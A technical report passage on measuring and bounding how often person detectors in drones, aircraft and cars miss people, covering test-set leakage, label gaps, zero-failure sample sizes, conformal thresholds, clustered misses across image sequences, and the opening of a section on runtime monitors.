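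A high miss rate in one group also doesn't prove that the feature the group shares is the cause. If people in dark clothes appear mostly in night images, the darkness may be the cause instead. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, propose pairing each person in the group with the most similar person outside it. Suppose a detector misses 30% of people in dark clothes and 10% of the others. If the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2 among pairs with the same light, distance and visibility, the clothes explain little of it. The researchers tested the method on 24,424 simulated pedestrians, using a network that labels pixels instead of drawing boxes. The network recognised some of the simulator's pedestrian figures less well than others, but the figure itself was the cause in only some of those cases.

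### Do the explanations predict new misses?

If an explanation is right, the detector should do badly on new images that fit it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. Two programs grouped images in which a network had failed to recognise an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each group, the students described the kind of image on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

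Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. Students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time when the better program grouped the errors, 49% with the other program, and 35% when students saw a random selection of errors. Grouping therefore helps, but even with the better program about one description in four was wrong.

The students could not have identified the wrong descriptions by examining the images more closely. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two programs. The programs deliberately collect errors, so a group may contain ten missed trains in snow even if the network recognises hundreds of other trains in snow. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

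Automatically generated explanations have the same problem. *VISLIX* (2025) uses a language model to suggest the most likely reason for individual errors by a person detector. It suggested that a wooden stick in someone's hand had caused one false alarm. That may be right, and engineers could test it by removing the stick from the image and running the detector again.

In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a second model rates how well each object fits. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. This test ruled out "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend, and the result was inconclusive for cars mostly hidden by trees because there were too few of them. For misses, an average of 79% of the ten objects that best matched a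 condition belonged to the corresponding group defined by human experts, compared with 72% for an earlier program, HiBug2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no such method will find a weakness that the test images barely cover.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also describes two ways to predict weak conditions that are absent from the test images. One replaces a label in a known weak condition with a similar label, and the other uses a language model to suggest difficult cases. Each method produced 40 predictions for a YOLO model that finds cars and pedestrians in street images. The model performed 64.6% below its overall level in the conditions from the first method and 18.0% below it in those from the second. These figures are averages over cars and pedestrians and are based on how well the boxes overlap, so they aren't miss rates for people. They do show that knowledge of past failures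 can help engineers decide what to test next.

Chen and colleagues also compared four detectors and found that, on average, 86% of their worst conditions were the same. They conclude that these conditions are hard for any detector. This is another reason to doubt that a second detector will help where the first does badly, although it doesn't show that the four miss the same individual people. The program also labelled 4,808 combinations of three features as weak for the YOLO model alone. With so many combinations, and as few as ten examples needed for each, some will look weak by chance.

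### Tracing a miss to training images

A detector's weights come from its training images, so an engineer may want to know which of those images led it to miss someone. Training-data attribution tries to answer this by estimating the influence of each image:

influence = average score after training with the image − average score after training without it

The averages are over several training runs because the random starting point also affects the score. Retraining the detector for each of 50,000 images would take too long, so engineers usually estimate each image's influence from how it would change the weights. They then inspect the images that lowered the person's score most. For a hiker missed at dusk, these might include dusk photographs in which someone forgot to draw boxes around the people. Training on them would teach the detector to treat such people as background, and the engineer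 could add the missing boxes.

The ranking can mislead. Removing one of ten almost identical training photographs changes little, so each appears unimportant even if the ten together matter a great deal. The estimates are also least reliable for changes to the training set that are large enough to alter the whole network. Most importantly, the method can rank only images that exist, so it cannot reveal that the detector missed the hiker because nobody had collected photographs of people lying down at dusk.

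Experiments on groups of images are easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues added 500 street images to a detector's training data, chosen from the conditions in which it did worst. Its average precision rose from 0.651 to 0.683. Adding 500 random images instead raised it only to 0.655. These figures are averages over five runs, so the larger gain probably came from the choice of images, and a shortage of such images had probably limited the detector.

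Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with bicycles partly hidden by a person. They retrained Faster R-CNN with more weight on training images of such bicycles, and its average recall for bicycles rose from 39.3% to 47.1%. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images raised it only to 41.1%. But the weighted version also used a different training method, which may account for some of the gain.

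## How is a miss rate measured, and how sure can one be of it?

A detector's measured miss rate depends on what testers count as a miss and on how closely the test images resemble the training images. Even a test with no misses proves little unless it includes thousands of separate encounters with people, rather than thousands of video frames of the same few people.

### One detector, several miss rates

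Suppose a drone films four people. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Images they appear in | Images in which the detector finds them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 |
| B | 30 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 0 |

B appears only in images that also show A, and the detector reports at least one of the two in 39 of A's 40 images. C and D always appear alone, and D is only 15 pixels tall. The same flight then gives five different miss rates:

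| What counts as a miss | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person in an image without a matching box | 46 of 100 | 46% |
| The same, ignoring people under 20 pixels tall | 36 of 90 | 40% |
| An image of people in which the detector reports nobody | 30 of 70 | 43% |
| An encounter without a single detection | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| An encounter with fewer than five detections | 2 of 4 | 50% |

A search team can act on one detection if an analyst notices it, so the fourth row is closest to the measure it needs. An aircraft that is about to land may need several detections in a row before it aborts, and a miss rate per image doesn't show whether misses were scattered or consecutive. In a road example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), tracking software drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more consecutive misses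 then lead to a crash with a stopped car.

The unit counted can change which flight has more to find. In Dumenčić and colleagues' drone tests on a Croatian mountain, one flight produced more images of people than another but fewer labelled people. Counting only people above a minimum size can exclude most of a test set. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), most people in VisDrone measure 32 pixels or less.

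The miss rate also depends on the overlap rule. In the earlier example, a box 14 pixels too far to the right counted as a miss under the usual IoU rule. Venkat and Anjali would count it as a hit, because they require only that the centre of the reported box lie inside the drawn box, enlarged by 1.5 pixels on each side.

Each of these rates also depends on the threshold. When Venkat and Anjali allowed one false alarm per photograph instead of one for every two photographs, their YOLO model's miss rate on HERIDAL fell from 55% to 47%.

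### Why average precision does not give the miss rate

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision. To calculate it, they sort the reported boxes by score, work down the list, and record the precision at each level of recall. Average precision is the mean of these values, so it covers every score threshold. Many benchmarks also average it over several overlap rules and kinds of object. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that average precision doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold in use.

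Average precision depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squares every score, the order and the average precision stay the same, but a hiker's score falls from 0.6 to 0.36. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector now misses a hiker it used to report.

After Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on darkened images, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 15.2% on the dimmest SARD images and RT-DETR had 13.4%. Yet at thresholds fixed in advance, Faster R-CNN found twice as many people as RT-DETR. A team comparing the two by average precision would have expected them to perform almost equally.

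### Test images the detector has already seen

A detector may find the person in a test photograph only because it saw the same photograph in training. Venkat and Anjali checked one published release of HERIDAL and found that 66 of its 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Some locations that seemed to occur only in the test set were training locations under another name. Venkat and Anjali make no claim about other releases, so their finding doesn't show that other HERIDAL results have the same flaw.

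Near-identical images in the training and test sets can also make the miss rate look lower than it is. A drone may photograph the same person on the same rock several times within a few seconds. If testers divide the images at random, some of these photographs end up in the training set and others in the test set.

Venkat and Anjali looked for this problem in HIT-UAV, a public collection of 2,898 thermal drone images. Judging by their numbering, the images appear to come from 39 separate recordings, each of which has images in both the published training set and the published test set. Trained and tested on those sets, a small detector they built found 32.7% of the people. When they kept each recording whole and tested the detector only on recordings it had not trained on, it found 12.3%, and its false alarms rose from 0.11 to 0.18 per image.

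They call this comparison exploratory and don't attribute the whole fall to leakage, meaning test information that reaches the training process. They inferred the recordings from image numbers and didn't check them against flight logs. They also chose some of the detector's settings using images from recordings that later served as tests, which may have raised the lower figure too. The two tests differ in more than leakage, since an unfamiliar recording can be harder even for a detector that has memorised nothing. The lower figure is still more relevant to a search team, which flies over new ground.

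Testers can avoid most leakage by keeping each flight or location entirely in one set. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) divides 66 fragments of rescue video so that all fragments from one original video are in the same set. Vinaykumar and Kamasani grouped SARD frames by part of the file name, which may not keep every flight together.

### People the annotators missed

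If both the annotators and the detector overlook someone, the test doesn't record a miss. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had experts recheck samples from four widely used datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs. The original annotations lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas its makers chose not to label.

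These figures cover many kinds of object, but an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), covers only pedestrians. The researchers rechecked 1,497 KITTI images in which annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. The annotators had missed between 42 and 683 others, depending on the smallest person counted, how sure the reviewers had to be, and whether the unlabelled areas are included.

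Suppose 100 people are visible in a set of aerial images and the annotators mark 80 of them. The detector finds 72 of the 80, and 5 of the 20 the annotators overlooked. The tester records those five correct detections as false alarms and reports a miss rate of 10%, but the true rate is 23%. The measured rate is too low because the annotators and the detector tend to overlook the same small or half-hidden people.

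Better labels can raise or lower a detector's score. On the new KITTI labels, average recall fell from 78.3% to 35.4% for a YOLO model trained on the original labels. It rose from 50.7% to 61.7% for Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, probably because it had already been finding objects that the first annotators left out. Although at least 11 people judged each object, the new labels still omitted between 3.8% and 11.6% of the visible objects in the four collections.

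Labels with gaps that large can't support a claim of one miss in 1,000. Testers can reduce the problem by placing people or mannequins in the scene and recording where each one is. The record then includes people who were completely hidden, whom no annotator could have marked. Ecologists who count birds in drone photographs have the same problem with hidden birds. *Airborne imagery does not preclude detectability issues in estimating bird colony size* treats the chance of counting a bird as a product of separate probabilities, including the probability that the bird is there and the probability that it is visible. If branches completely hide 20% of the people in a forest and the detector misses 10% of the rest, the search misses 28% in total.

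### How many encounters without a miss?

Suppose a detector misses a share p of people, and a tester runs it on n independent encounters. The probability that it misses nobody is:

P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, this probability falls just below 5% at 2,995 encounters. A detector with that miss rate, or a higher one, would therefore get through 2,995 encounters without a miss less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees no misses can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The general formula for the number of encounters is:

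n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 14,978 |

The last row corresponds to the limit in Pai's airport-sign example. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives approximately the number of encounters needed if the detector misses no one. If it misses one person during the test, the tester needs about 4,740 encounters in total, instead of 2,995, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. At ten encounters a day, the longer test would take more than 15 months.

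The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit, which also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test. The calculation assumes a single test of a detector that no longer changes. If a company tests ten detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. If engineers retrain a detector after a miss, the count restarts because the retrained detector is a new one.

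### Why video frames are not separate trials

A drone that films one person for 100 seconds at 30 frames per second records 3,000 frames, but these are close to 3,000 copies of a single trial, because the person, their clothes and the light hardly change. Even if the detector finds the person in every frame, that doesn't justify putting 3,000 into the formula and concluding that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

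*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that, for road vehicles, a detector's successes and failures persist from frame to frame because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Keeping only two frames per second, as the maritime study does, makes the frame count less misleading but doesn't make the remaining frames independent.

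A hundred photographs of one hillside are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Testers can correct for this by resampling whole flights or locations. For Venkat and Anjali's HERIDAL test, which covers 15 locations, a computer would draw 15 locations at random with all their photographs, allowing repeats, and calculate the recall over everyone in them. It would do this many times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results would be the confidence interval.

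The interval this produces is wide. For a recall of 44.9%, it runs from 37.7% to 61.0%. Treating the 3,091 people as independent would have given about 43% to 47%. The width of the interval also allows a rough estimate of how many independent people the test is worth:

effective number = r × (1 − r) / s²

Here r is the recall and s is the standard error, about a quarter of the interval's width. For HERIDAL, this gives 0.449 × 0.551 / 0.059², or about 70 people, partly because one location contains 1,312 of the 3,091. For the YOLO model that Venkat and Anjali tested on thermal images, the same calculation reduces 12,312 people to about 470.

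The effect also occurs outside drone research. In a test of video models unrelated to finding people, *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) reports intervals up to 2.12 times as wide after resampling whole videos instead of single trials. Vinaykumar and Kamasani resampled single images, so their intervals for SARD, whose images come from video, are probably too narrow.

Resampling doesn't work when a test contains no misses, because every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to a single point. The tester has to go back to the zero-failure formula and count independent units. If a detector missed nobody at 15 locations, the tester could conclude only that it would miss someone at fewer than 18% of locations of the same kind.

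### Weighting by the expected conditions

To estimate a miss rate for a particular operator, testers can combine separate results for each condition. Dong and colleagues do this with a weighted sum:

λ = Σ wᵢ × λᵢ

In this formula, λᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is the share of use that takes place in that condition. The table applies the formula to one detector and two operators, using invented numbers.

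| Condition | Miss rate | Share of encounters, summer operator | Share of encounters, winter operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, daylight | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| Among trees, daylight | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Dusk | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **10%** | **26%** |

A test set with equal numbers of people in each condition would give a miss rate of 28%, which is wrong for both operators. If the tester reports each condition separately, both can still use the results by applying their own weights.

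The zero-failure formula also requires a test whose mix of conditions matches the operator's encounters, and even then it limits only the overall miss rate. Suppose 1% of an operator's encounters take place at dusk, and the detector has no misses in a representative test of 2,995 encounters. About 30 of those encounters were at dusk. Thirty encounters without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of 9% at dusk, even though the full test supports an overall rate below 1 in 1,000.

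Dong and colleagues split the possible inputs into cells much smaller than "dusk", within which the right answer shouldn't change. They then estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell and how often the classifier fails there. They assume that the available data match actual use, but concede that developers often collect balanced data instead. Photographs have far too many cells to check them all, so they evaluate a sample.

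Their results on three simple problems, in which each input is two numbers, are a reason for caution. The method put upper limits of 0.49%, 0.83% and 0.53% on the failure rates, but the classifiers' error rates on ordinary test data were higher, at 1.8%, 8.0% and 0.79%. One likely reason for the gap is that in cells without any data, the method takes the classifier's most common answer as the right one. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there.

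### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything engineers knew before the test, such as the record of an earlier version. Bayesian methods combine this prior knowledge with the test results, but an optimistic assumption can then influence the estimate more than the test results do. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk by using only beliefs that assessors can defend and calculating the worst result consistent with them.

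Suppose assessors are 90% sure, before the test, that a detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000. They want to be 95% sure that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the detector misses exactly 1 in 10,000 if they are right, and just over 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. After n encounters without a miss, their confidence is at least:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

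This reaches 95% after 830 encounters. If the assessors had been only 50% sure at the start, they would have needed 3,270, more than the ordinary formula requires. The saving therefore depends on whether they can justify starting 90% sure, which is difficult for a detector about to fly in unfamiliar conditions.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they apply similar methods to a car's safety monitor, which repeatedly decides whether to intervene. They count each decision as one trial but warn that successive decisions are independent "only approximate[ly], at best".

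They also show that records which don't distinguish misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their made-up log contains 50,000 decisions, with two misses and two false alarms. Two misses in 50,000 decisions may look excellent, but the miss rate depends on how often intervention was necessary, which the log would need to show. If it was necessary only 500 times, the monitor missed 1 case in 250.

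### Setting the threshold to meet a limit

Conformal methods turn the task around. An engineer names the highest acceptable miss rate, and the method finds a threshold that meets it without retraining the detector. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, developed a version for object detectors. Its first step, as Taylor and colleagues apply it, uses n calibration images with known objects. For each possible threshold, the engineer calculates the share of objects missed in each image and averages these shares to get R. The method picks the highest threshold for which:

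n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the acceptable miss rate. With 200 images and α = 20%, R can be at most 19.6%. R averages the miss rates of the individual images, so missing a person who is alone in an image raises R more than missing one person in a crowd.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula needs 999 images without a miss, about a third of the 2,995 encounters above. It needs fewer because it guarantees only that the miss rate, averaged over possible sets of calibration images, stays within the limit. A particular set can still produce a threshold whose miss rate exceeds the limit. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes another method, for binary classifiers, that keeps the error below the limit with high probability.

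Both kinds of guarantee require new images to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions. Taylor and colleagues used road images to test what happens when the conditions differ. With the limit on the miss rate set at 20%, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. In a second set of images, thresholds set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far more than an aircraft or an analyst could handle.

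A conformal guarantee may also cover something other than misses. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses the approach to check how accurately a landing system places its boxes around a runway. A similar guarantee for a person detector would not limit how many people it misses entirely.

A detector may be unable to meet a miss-rate limit at any threshold. Venkat and Anjali's YOLO model could not have met a limit of 10% on HERIDAL, because it produced no usable box for 19% of the people.

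## How does a miss rate per image become a risk per flight?

An aircraft usually records many images of a person before it has to act, so its detector can miss the person in some of them and still raise the alarm in time. If the misses are independent, a detector that misses the person in one image in ten may fail in only one encounter in 20,000. But misses tend to cluster, because a person who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. A detector with the same average miss rate may then fail in one encounter in 100.

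### From a limit per flight to a limit per image

Pai starts from an acceptable risk and works back to the miss rate it allows. The example is again the airport-sign warning system, which Pai adapted from a case study, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The pilots also look for signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The fault tree allows the detector 0.0004 failures per flight. Pai halves this limit to 0.0002 per taxi operation, or one failure in 5,000 operations, mainly because an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average.

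The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign. This number depends on how fast the aircraft taxis (up to 30 knots), how long the pilot takes to react (3 seconds), how hard the aircraft brakes, and how far away the detector has to work (up to 85 metres). The aircraft travels about 66 of the 85 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. If nothing else takes time, it covers the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, so the 12 images show almost the same scene.

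The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If every image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here i is the number of missed images, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from the 12. For seven misses, C(12, 7) is 792, so with p = 0.1 the term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The terms for eight or more misses add little, and the total is about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

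The probability of failure reaches 0.0002 when the miss rate per image, p, is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at no more than 0.1.

The highest allowable miss rate depends heavily on the number of hits required. By the same formula, it is 0.17 if five hits are enough, but only 0.08 if the system needs seven. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead, and chose five hits and a miss rate of up to 0.19. For that choice, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 0.0004, twice Pai's limit.

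Requiring fewer hits also makes it easier for the system to confirm a sign that isn't there. The calculation leaves out these false alarms because Pai considers only operations in which a sign is present. Pai acknowledges that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Why 26,393 test images?

Engineers can't measure the true miss rate exactly, so they need enough test images to be sure that it is below 0.124. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a measured rate will be far from the true one:

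n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In this formula, n is the number of independent test images, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The formula gives 26,393 images. If the detector misses 10% of them, engineers can be confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. At that rate, if misses are independent, they would cause about one failure in 10,000 operations, which is half the limit.

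Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so its estimate of the number of images needed is pessimistic. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce that number. With the same ε and δ, the approximation gives about 6,800 images.

Both calculations require independent images from the conditions in which the system will operate. The safest way to obtain 26,393 independent images would be to take one from each of 26,393 approaches. But such a test can't show whether misses cluster within an approach, because it includes only one image of each.

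### The same average with a much higher risk

Suppose that the detector misses every image in 1% of encounters, perhaps because the sign is dirty or the sun is behind it. In the other 99%, it misses each image independently with a probability of about 0.091. Its average miss rate is still 0.1:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 ≈ 0.1

The system always fails in the 1% of encounters that the detector misses completely. In the other 99%, it fails about 0.003% of the time. The overall probability of failure is therefore about 1%, which is 200 times the result for independent misses and 50 times the limit. The detector still meets the required miss rate of 0.1 per image.

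Runs of misses shorter than a whole encounter can also have this effect. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues model a car's missed detections with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the previous image. They point out that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error. The table applies this kind of chain, and some other patterns, to Pai's 12 images, with an average miss rate of 0.1 in every row.

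| How the misses fall | Probability of failure | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| In every image of 1% of encounters, and independently in the rest | 0.010 | 50 |
| In runs, with a 50% chance that another miss follows each one | 0.011 | 54 |
| In runs, with an 80% chance that another miss follows each one | 0.057 | 290 |
| Seven times in 17% of encounters, and never in the rest | 0.17 | 860 |

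In the third row, runs of misses average only two images, yet the system fails about as often as in the second row. The last row is the worst case for this average. To be sure of meeting the limit under any pattern of misses, a detector could miss at most about one image in 8,600.

A detector can also meet the limit with a much higher miss rate. If it misses the sign in the first six images of every approach, when the sign is far away, and finds it in the last six, it misses the sign in half of all images but the system never fails. Meeting the per-image requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that the system is safe, and a system can be safe without meeting it.

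Assuming independence also exaggerates the benefit of taking more images. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calculates how often aircraft that exchange position messages would fail to notice that they are on course to come too close. It treats each message as an independent chance to detect the conflict. With 5 seconds' warning, the probability of missing every chance is 0.319%, and with 7 seconds it falls to 0.025%. Under the same assumption, doubling Pai's images to 24 and the required hits to 12 would have an even larger effect, reducing the probability of failure to less than one in ten million. But if there are 1% of signs that the detector misses in every image, the system will still fail in 1% of encounters.

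### Do aerial detectors miss the same people repeatedly?

The aerial evidence suggests that hit rates differ between people. At the best settings that Venkat and Anjali tried, the walker was among the detector's top results in 92% of frames from 117 metres, but the motionless person in earth-coloured clothes was among them in at most 7.5% of frames from 60 metres and above. If these were the hit rates for single images and misses were otherwise independent, a rule requiring 6 hits in 12 images would miss the walker in about one in 86,000 encounters and find the motionless person in at most about one in 9,000. A risk calculated from their average hit rate would therefore be wrong for both.

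Miss rates can differ as much between flights as between people. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* compares two detectors that use ordinary images with one that uses a camera recording changes in brightness. In one of the five test recordings, all three had an average precision close to zero for people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that three detectors missed everyone in dim simulated light, so a hundred images of a person in that light would be no more useful than one.

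None of these studies measured the probability that a detector misses someone throughout a landing approach. Measuring it would require every image from many separate encounters, and the flights over the trail involved very few people.

### Pai's answer to the objection

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the detector on dependent data, such as real image sequences.

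This answer works if engineers test complete encounters against the original limit of 0.0002, which is also one of Pai's requirements. Under the zero-failure formula, they would need 14,978 encounters without a failure. The detector that misses 1% of signs completely would fail in about 150 of them, so the test would expose it.

But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the limit "by construction", and that even a detector that fails systematically will meet the limit if it satisfies the requirements. This is true only because the requirements include the limit. An engineer who checked only the miss rate of 0.1 per image would approve a detector that fails 50 times as often as the limit allows.

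Pai's limit on the share of images missed within one encounter doesn't solve the problem either. The limit is 0.187, which allows two misses in 12 images. A detector with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 exceeds it in 11% of encounters. The detector that completely misses 1% of signs exceeds it in slightly under 10%, so it looks better by this measure, although it is far more dangerous.

The per-image requirement can't replace test encounters, but it is still useful during development. Before paying for thousands of encounters, engineers can use it to estimate how good the detector needs to be. A detector with scattered misses and a miss rate well above 0.124 has little chance of passing.

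### Losing an object that the detector has already found

Many systems use a tracker, a program that links detections from one image to the next and stores where an object was. Scattered misses then do little harm, but a long run of them can be dangerous. *The missing link* works through such a case more fully than any aerial study. It examines a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour, using a laser-based detector that produces ten results per second.

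As in the earlier tracking example, the tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. During those five frames, the car stops braking and may even accelerate. In the worst case, after 0.48 seconds it can no longer avoid a collision. The 14 misses together take 1.4 seconds.

The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary traffic. If those misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion billion. Some interrupted sequences are also dangerous, so *The missing link* more cautiously counts any 14 misses among the 55 frames of the longest approach. It still assumes independence and adds a margin for the limited number of test frames. The result is about one dangerous approach in 10,000.

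Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of that figure, although they make up only about 4% of the data and the detector missed vehicles slightly less often in them. Because the test contained only 67 crowded frames, the margin raised the miss rate there from 4.5% to 11%, compared with 6.7% in ordinary traffic. A failure requires many misses at once, so this difference per frame makes a dangerous approach about 180 times as likely in crowded scenes as in ordinary traffic.

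The paper concedes that if a detector misses an unusual-looking car in one frame, it will probably miss it in every later frame as well. If one in 10,000 stopped vehicles were missed this way, the calculated risk would double, and a test of 67 or even 1,500 separate frames would be unlikely to include such a vehicle.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same tracker case to a camera detector, but uses the miss rate per frame, about 23% including a margin, as the probability of a dangerous approach without converting it from frames to sequences. At that rate, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames would be about 40%, assuming misses are independent. An engineer who skips the conversion can therefore underestimate the risk, even when a single missed frame is harmless.

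Assuming that misses are independent can also make a tracker fail. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* gives the example of a tracker that assigns a 99.9% probability to a car's existence before the detector misses the car three times in a row. If the tracker treats the misses as independent, with a probability of 5% each, the car's probability of existence falls to 11%, and the tracker may discard a real car. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 87.5%. In tests on road data, allowing for persistent misses raised a common tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a weak detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong one.

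A tracker that retains detections for longer could help when an aircraft detects someone early in its descent and then loses them in glare, but not when the detector never finds the person.

### From airport signs to people on a landing pad

Pai's method works for people only if its assumptions also hold for them. Airports put up signs of a standard design for pilots to see, while a person on a landing pad may be lying down, partly hidden or wearing the same colour as the ground. The binomial formula also uses one miss rate for all 12 images. During a descent from 117 metres to 9 metres, a person's size in the image changes so much that engineers would need a separate rate for each height.

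Engineers can remove some of the dependence between misses by calculating the risk separately for each set of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that it is rarely adequate to model a learned component with a single failure rate and independent trials. They tested a YOLO model on road images, and it detected 65% of the people both overall and in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it detected 5 of 22 people, from which they estimate a recall of 25%. If the system must detect a person in at least 6 of 12 images to confirm them, and misses are independent within each set of conditions, it would fail to confirm about 8% of people in clear daylight and 95% in the fog.

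The method of Herd and colleagues still assumes a roughly constant miss rate within each set of conditions. Separating fog from clear weather doesn't help if the detector repeatedly misses people in grey clothes in both. Engineers therefore also need to examine complete encounters within each set of conditions, especially those in which the detector never found the person.

To get from an encounter to a flight, engineers also need to know how often encounters happen:

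risk per flight ≈ encounters per flight × probability of failure per encounter

The approximation works when both the risk and the number of encounters are small. In the earlier landing example, someone is in the landing area in one landing out of 100, and the operator accepts at most one accident per million landings. Suppose the aircraft has no backup check and its detector misses 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the rule of 6 hits in 12 images leads to about one accident in two million landings, which is within the limit. If the detector instead misses 1% of people in all 12 images, while still missing 10% of images on average, there are about 100 accidents per million landings.

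## Can a runtime monitor catch a missed person?

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a detector or its inputs during a flight and raises an alarm when the detector's output should not be trusted. It can catch misses that occur under measurable conditions, such as darkness, blur or excessive altitude. It is much less likely to catch a miss in an image that looks ordinary.

### The probability of an uncaught miss

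A monitor reduces the risk from missed people only if it raises the alarm when the detector misses someone:

P(uncaught miss) = P(miss) × P(monitor stays quiet | miss)

The last term is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm given that the detector has missed someone. In the earlier landing example, an aircraft without a backup check is allowed to miss at most one person in 10,000. If its detector misses one person in 100, the monitor can fail to flag at most one in 100 of those misses.

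A monitor's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right, doesn't give this probability. Misses are rare, so accuracy depends mostly on what the monitor does when nothing is wrong. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that accuracy can mislead for this reason. The table shows three hypothetical monitors over 10,000 encounters, including 100 in which the detector misses the person.

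| Monitor | Misses caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Uncaught misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99% | 100 |
| Raises few alarms | 20 | 99 | 98% | 80 |
| Raises many alarms | 80 | 990 | 90% | 20 |

The least accurate monitor leaves the fewest people at risk, so accuracy can be misleading. The share of misses caught can be misleading too, because a monitor that sounds at random in 40% of encounters catches about 40% of the misses. A useful monitor must be more likely to sound when the detector has missed someone than when it hasn't.

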